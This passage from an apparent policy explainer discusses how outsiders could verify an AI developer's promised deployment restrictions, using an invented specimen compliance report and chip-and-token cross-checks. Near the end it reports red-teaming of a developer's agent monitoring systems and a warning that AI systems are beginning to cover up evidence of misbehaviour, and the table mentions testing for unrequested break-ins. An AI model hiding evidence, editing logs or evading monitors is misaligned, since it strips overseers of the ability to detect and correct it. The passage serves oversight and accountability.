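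A developer can still use these laws to make its promise more credible. California holds large developers to their published frameworks, so a restriction written into a framework carries more legal weight than one announced in a blog post. But the state would need evidence that the developer had broken the restriction.

### A specimen compliance report

The sample form below is invented, including its numbers, and no law or developer uses it. The form builds on the example of a developer that promises to serve its newest model only to 500 vetted customers, from one data centre and without internet tools. Before the restriction, the model processed 500 billion tokens a day on 50,000 chips.

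| Line | Specimen entry for one month | Evidence | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model N, version 3.1, with no other variants in use | Fingerprint of the weights, and a sample of answers run again | Evaluator with access to the weights |
| Classes of user | 480 vetted customers and 50 employees | Account and vetting records | Auditor allowed to see customer data |
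| Daily volume | 70 billion tokens for customers and 30 billion for employees | Server logs and electricity readings | Auditor, with the data centre's operator |
| Tools enabled | Code execution without internet access | Tests from ordinary approved accounts, and network settings | Any approved customer for the public tools, and an evaluator for internal ones |
| Internal uses | Safety testing and repair of the model, with no capabilities research | Access logs, spending by team, and private interviews | Embedded evaluator |
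| Exceptions granted | One hospital group keeps web search until the 20th | Signed approval with a reason and an end date | Evaluator and the hospital group |
| Incidents | A settings error gave nine customers web search for six hours | Monitoring logs, customer reports and staff reports | Regulator and the affected customers |
| Chips reassigned | 30,000 now serve an older model and 10,000 are off | Job records, meters and a site visit | Data centre's operator or an inspector |
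| Condition for widening access | No unrequested break-in during 150,000 test sessions with web search on | Full test results, including failed runs | Evaluator that ran the tests itself |

No single outsider could confirm every line. METR's access at Anthropic would let it check the lines on internal use and perhaps the model's version, but not the line on customers if account records count as customer data. A financial auditor could check customer records but might not know how to test a model. The developer would need at least two monitors, or one with wider access than METR now has.

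An inspector can also check some lines of the report against each other. Each chip used to handle 10 million tokens a day, so the declared 100 billion tokens should need about 10,000 chips. Together with the 30,000 chips serving the older model and the 10,000 that are off, this accounts for all 50,000. If the inspector found 15,000 chips running the restricted model, the extra 5,000 could be processing another 50 billion tokens a day. The chips might also be running less efficiently, so the mismatch would justify questions but would not prove a violation.

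The developer should count tokens instead of sessions, because a session may be one question from a customer or hours of work by an agent. In the specimen, 50 employees produce 30% of the volume, so a report that gave only the number of users would make their use look negligible.

The line for incidents is the easiest to get wrong in good faith, because a developer may report none when its monitors have missed some. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Developers should therefore include in the report when someone last tested their monitors, and agents should not be able to edit the logs used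 to prepare it.

Most of the report could be public. Customer names, chip locations and details of unrepaired faults should go only to the auditor or regulator. If the developer also wants to keep its total volume secret, the evaluator could publish whether volume had stayed below an agreed limit.

A monthly report would still be too slow for the shortest restrictions. A developer could solve this by notifying its evaluator on the day a restriction starts and again before it ends. In OpenAI's September pause, notice on the first day would have given an evaluator 11 days to examine the restriction.
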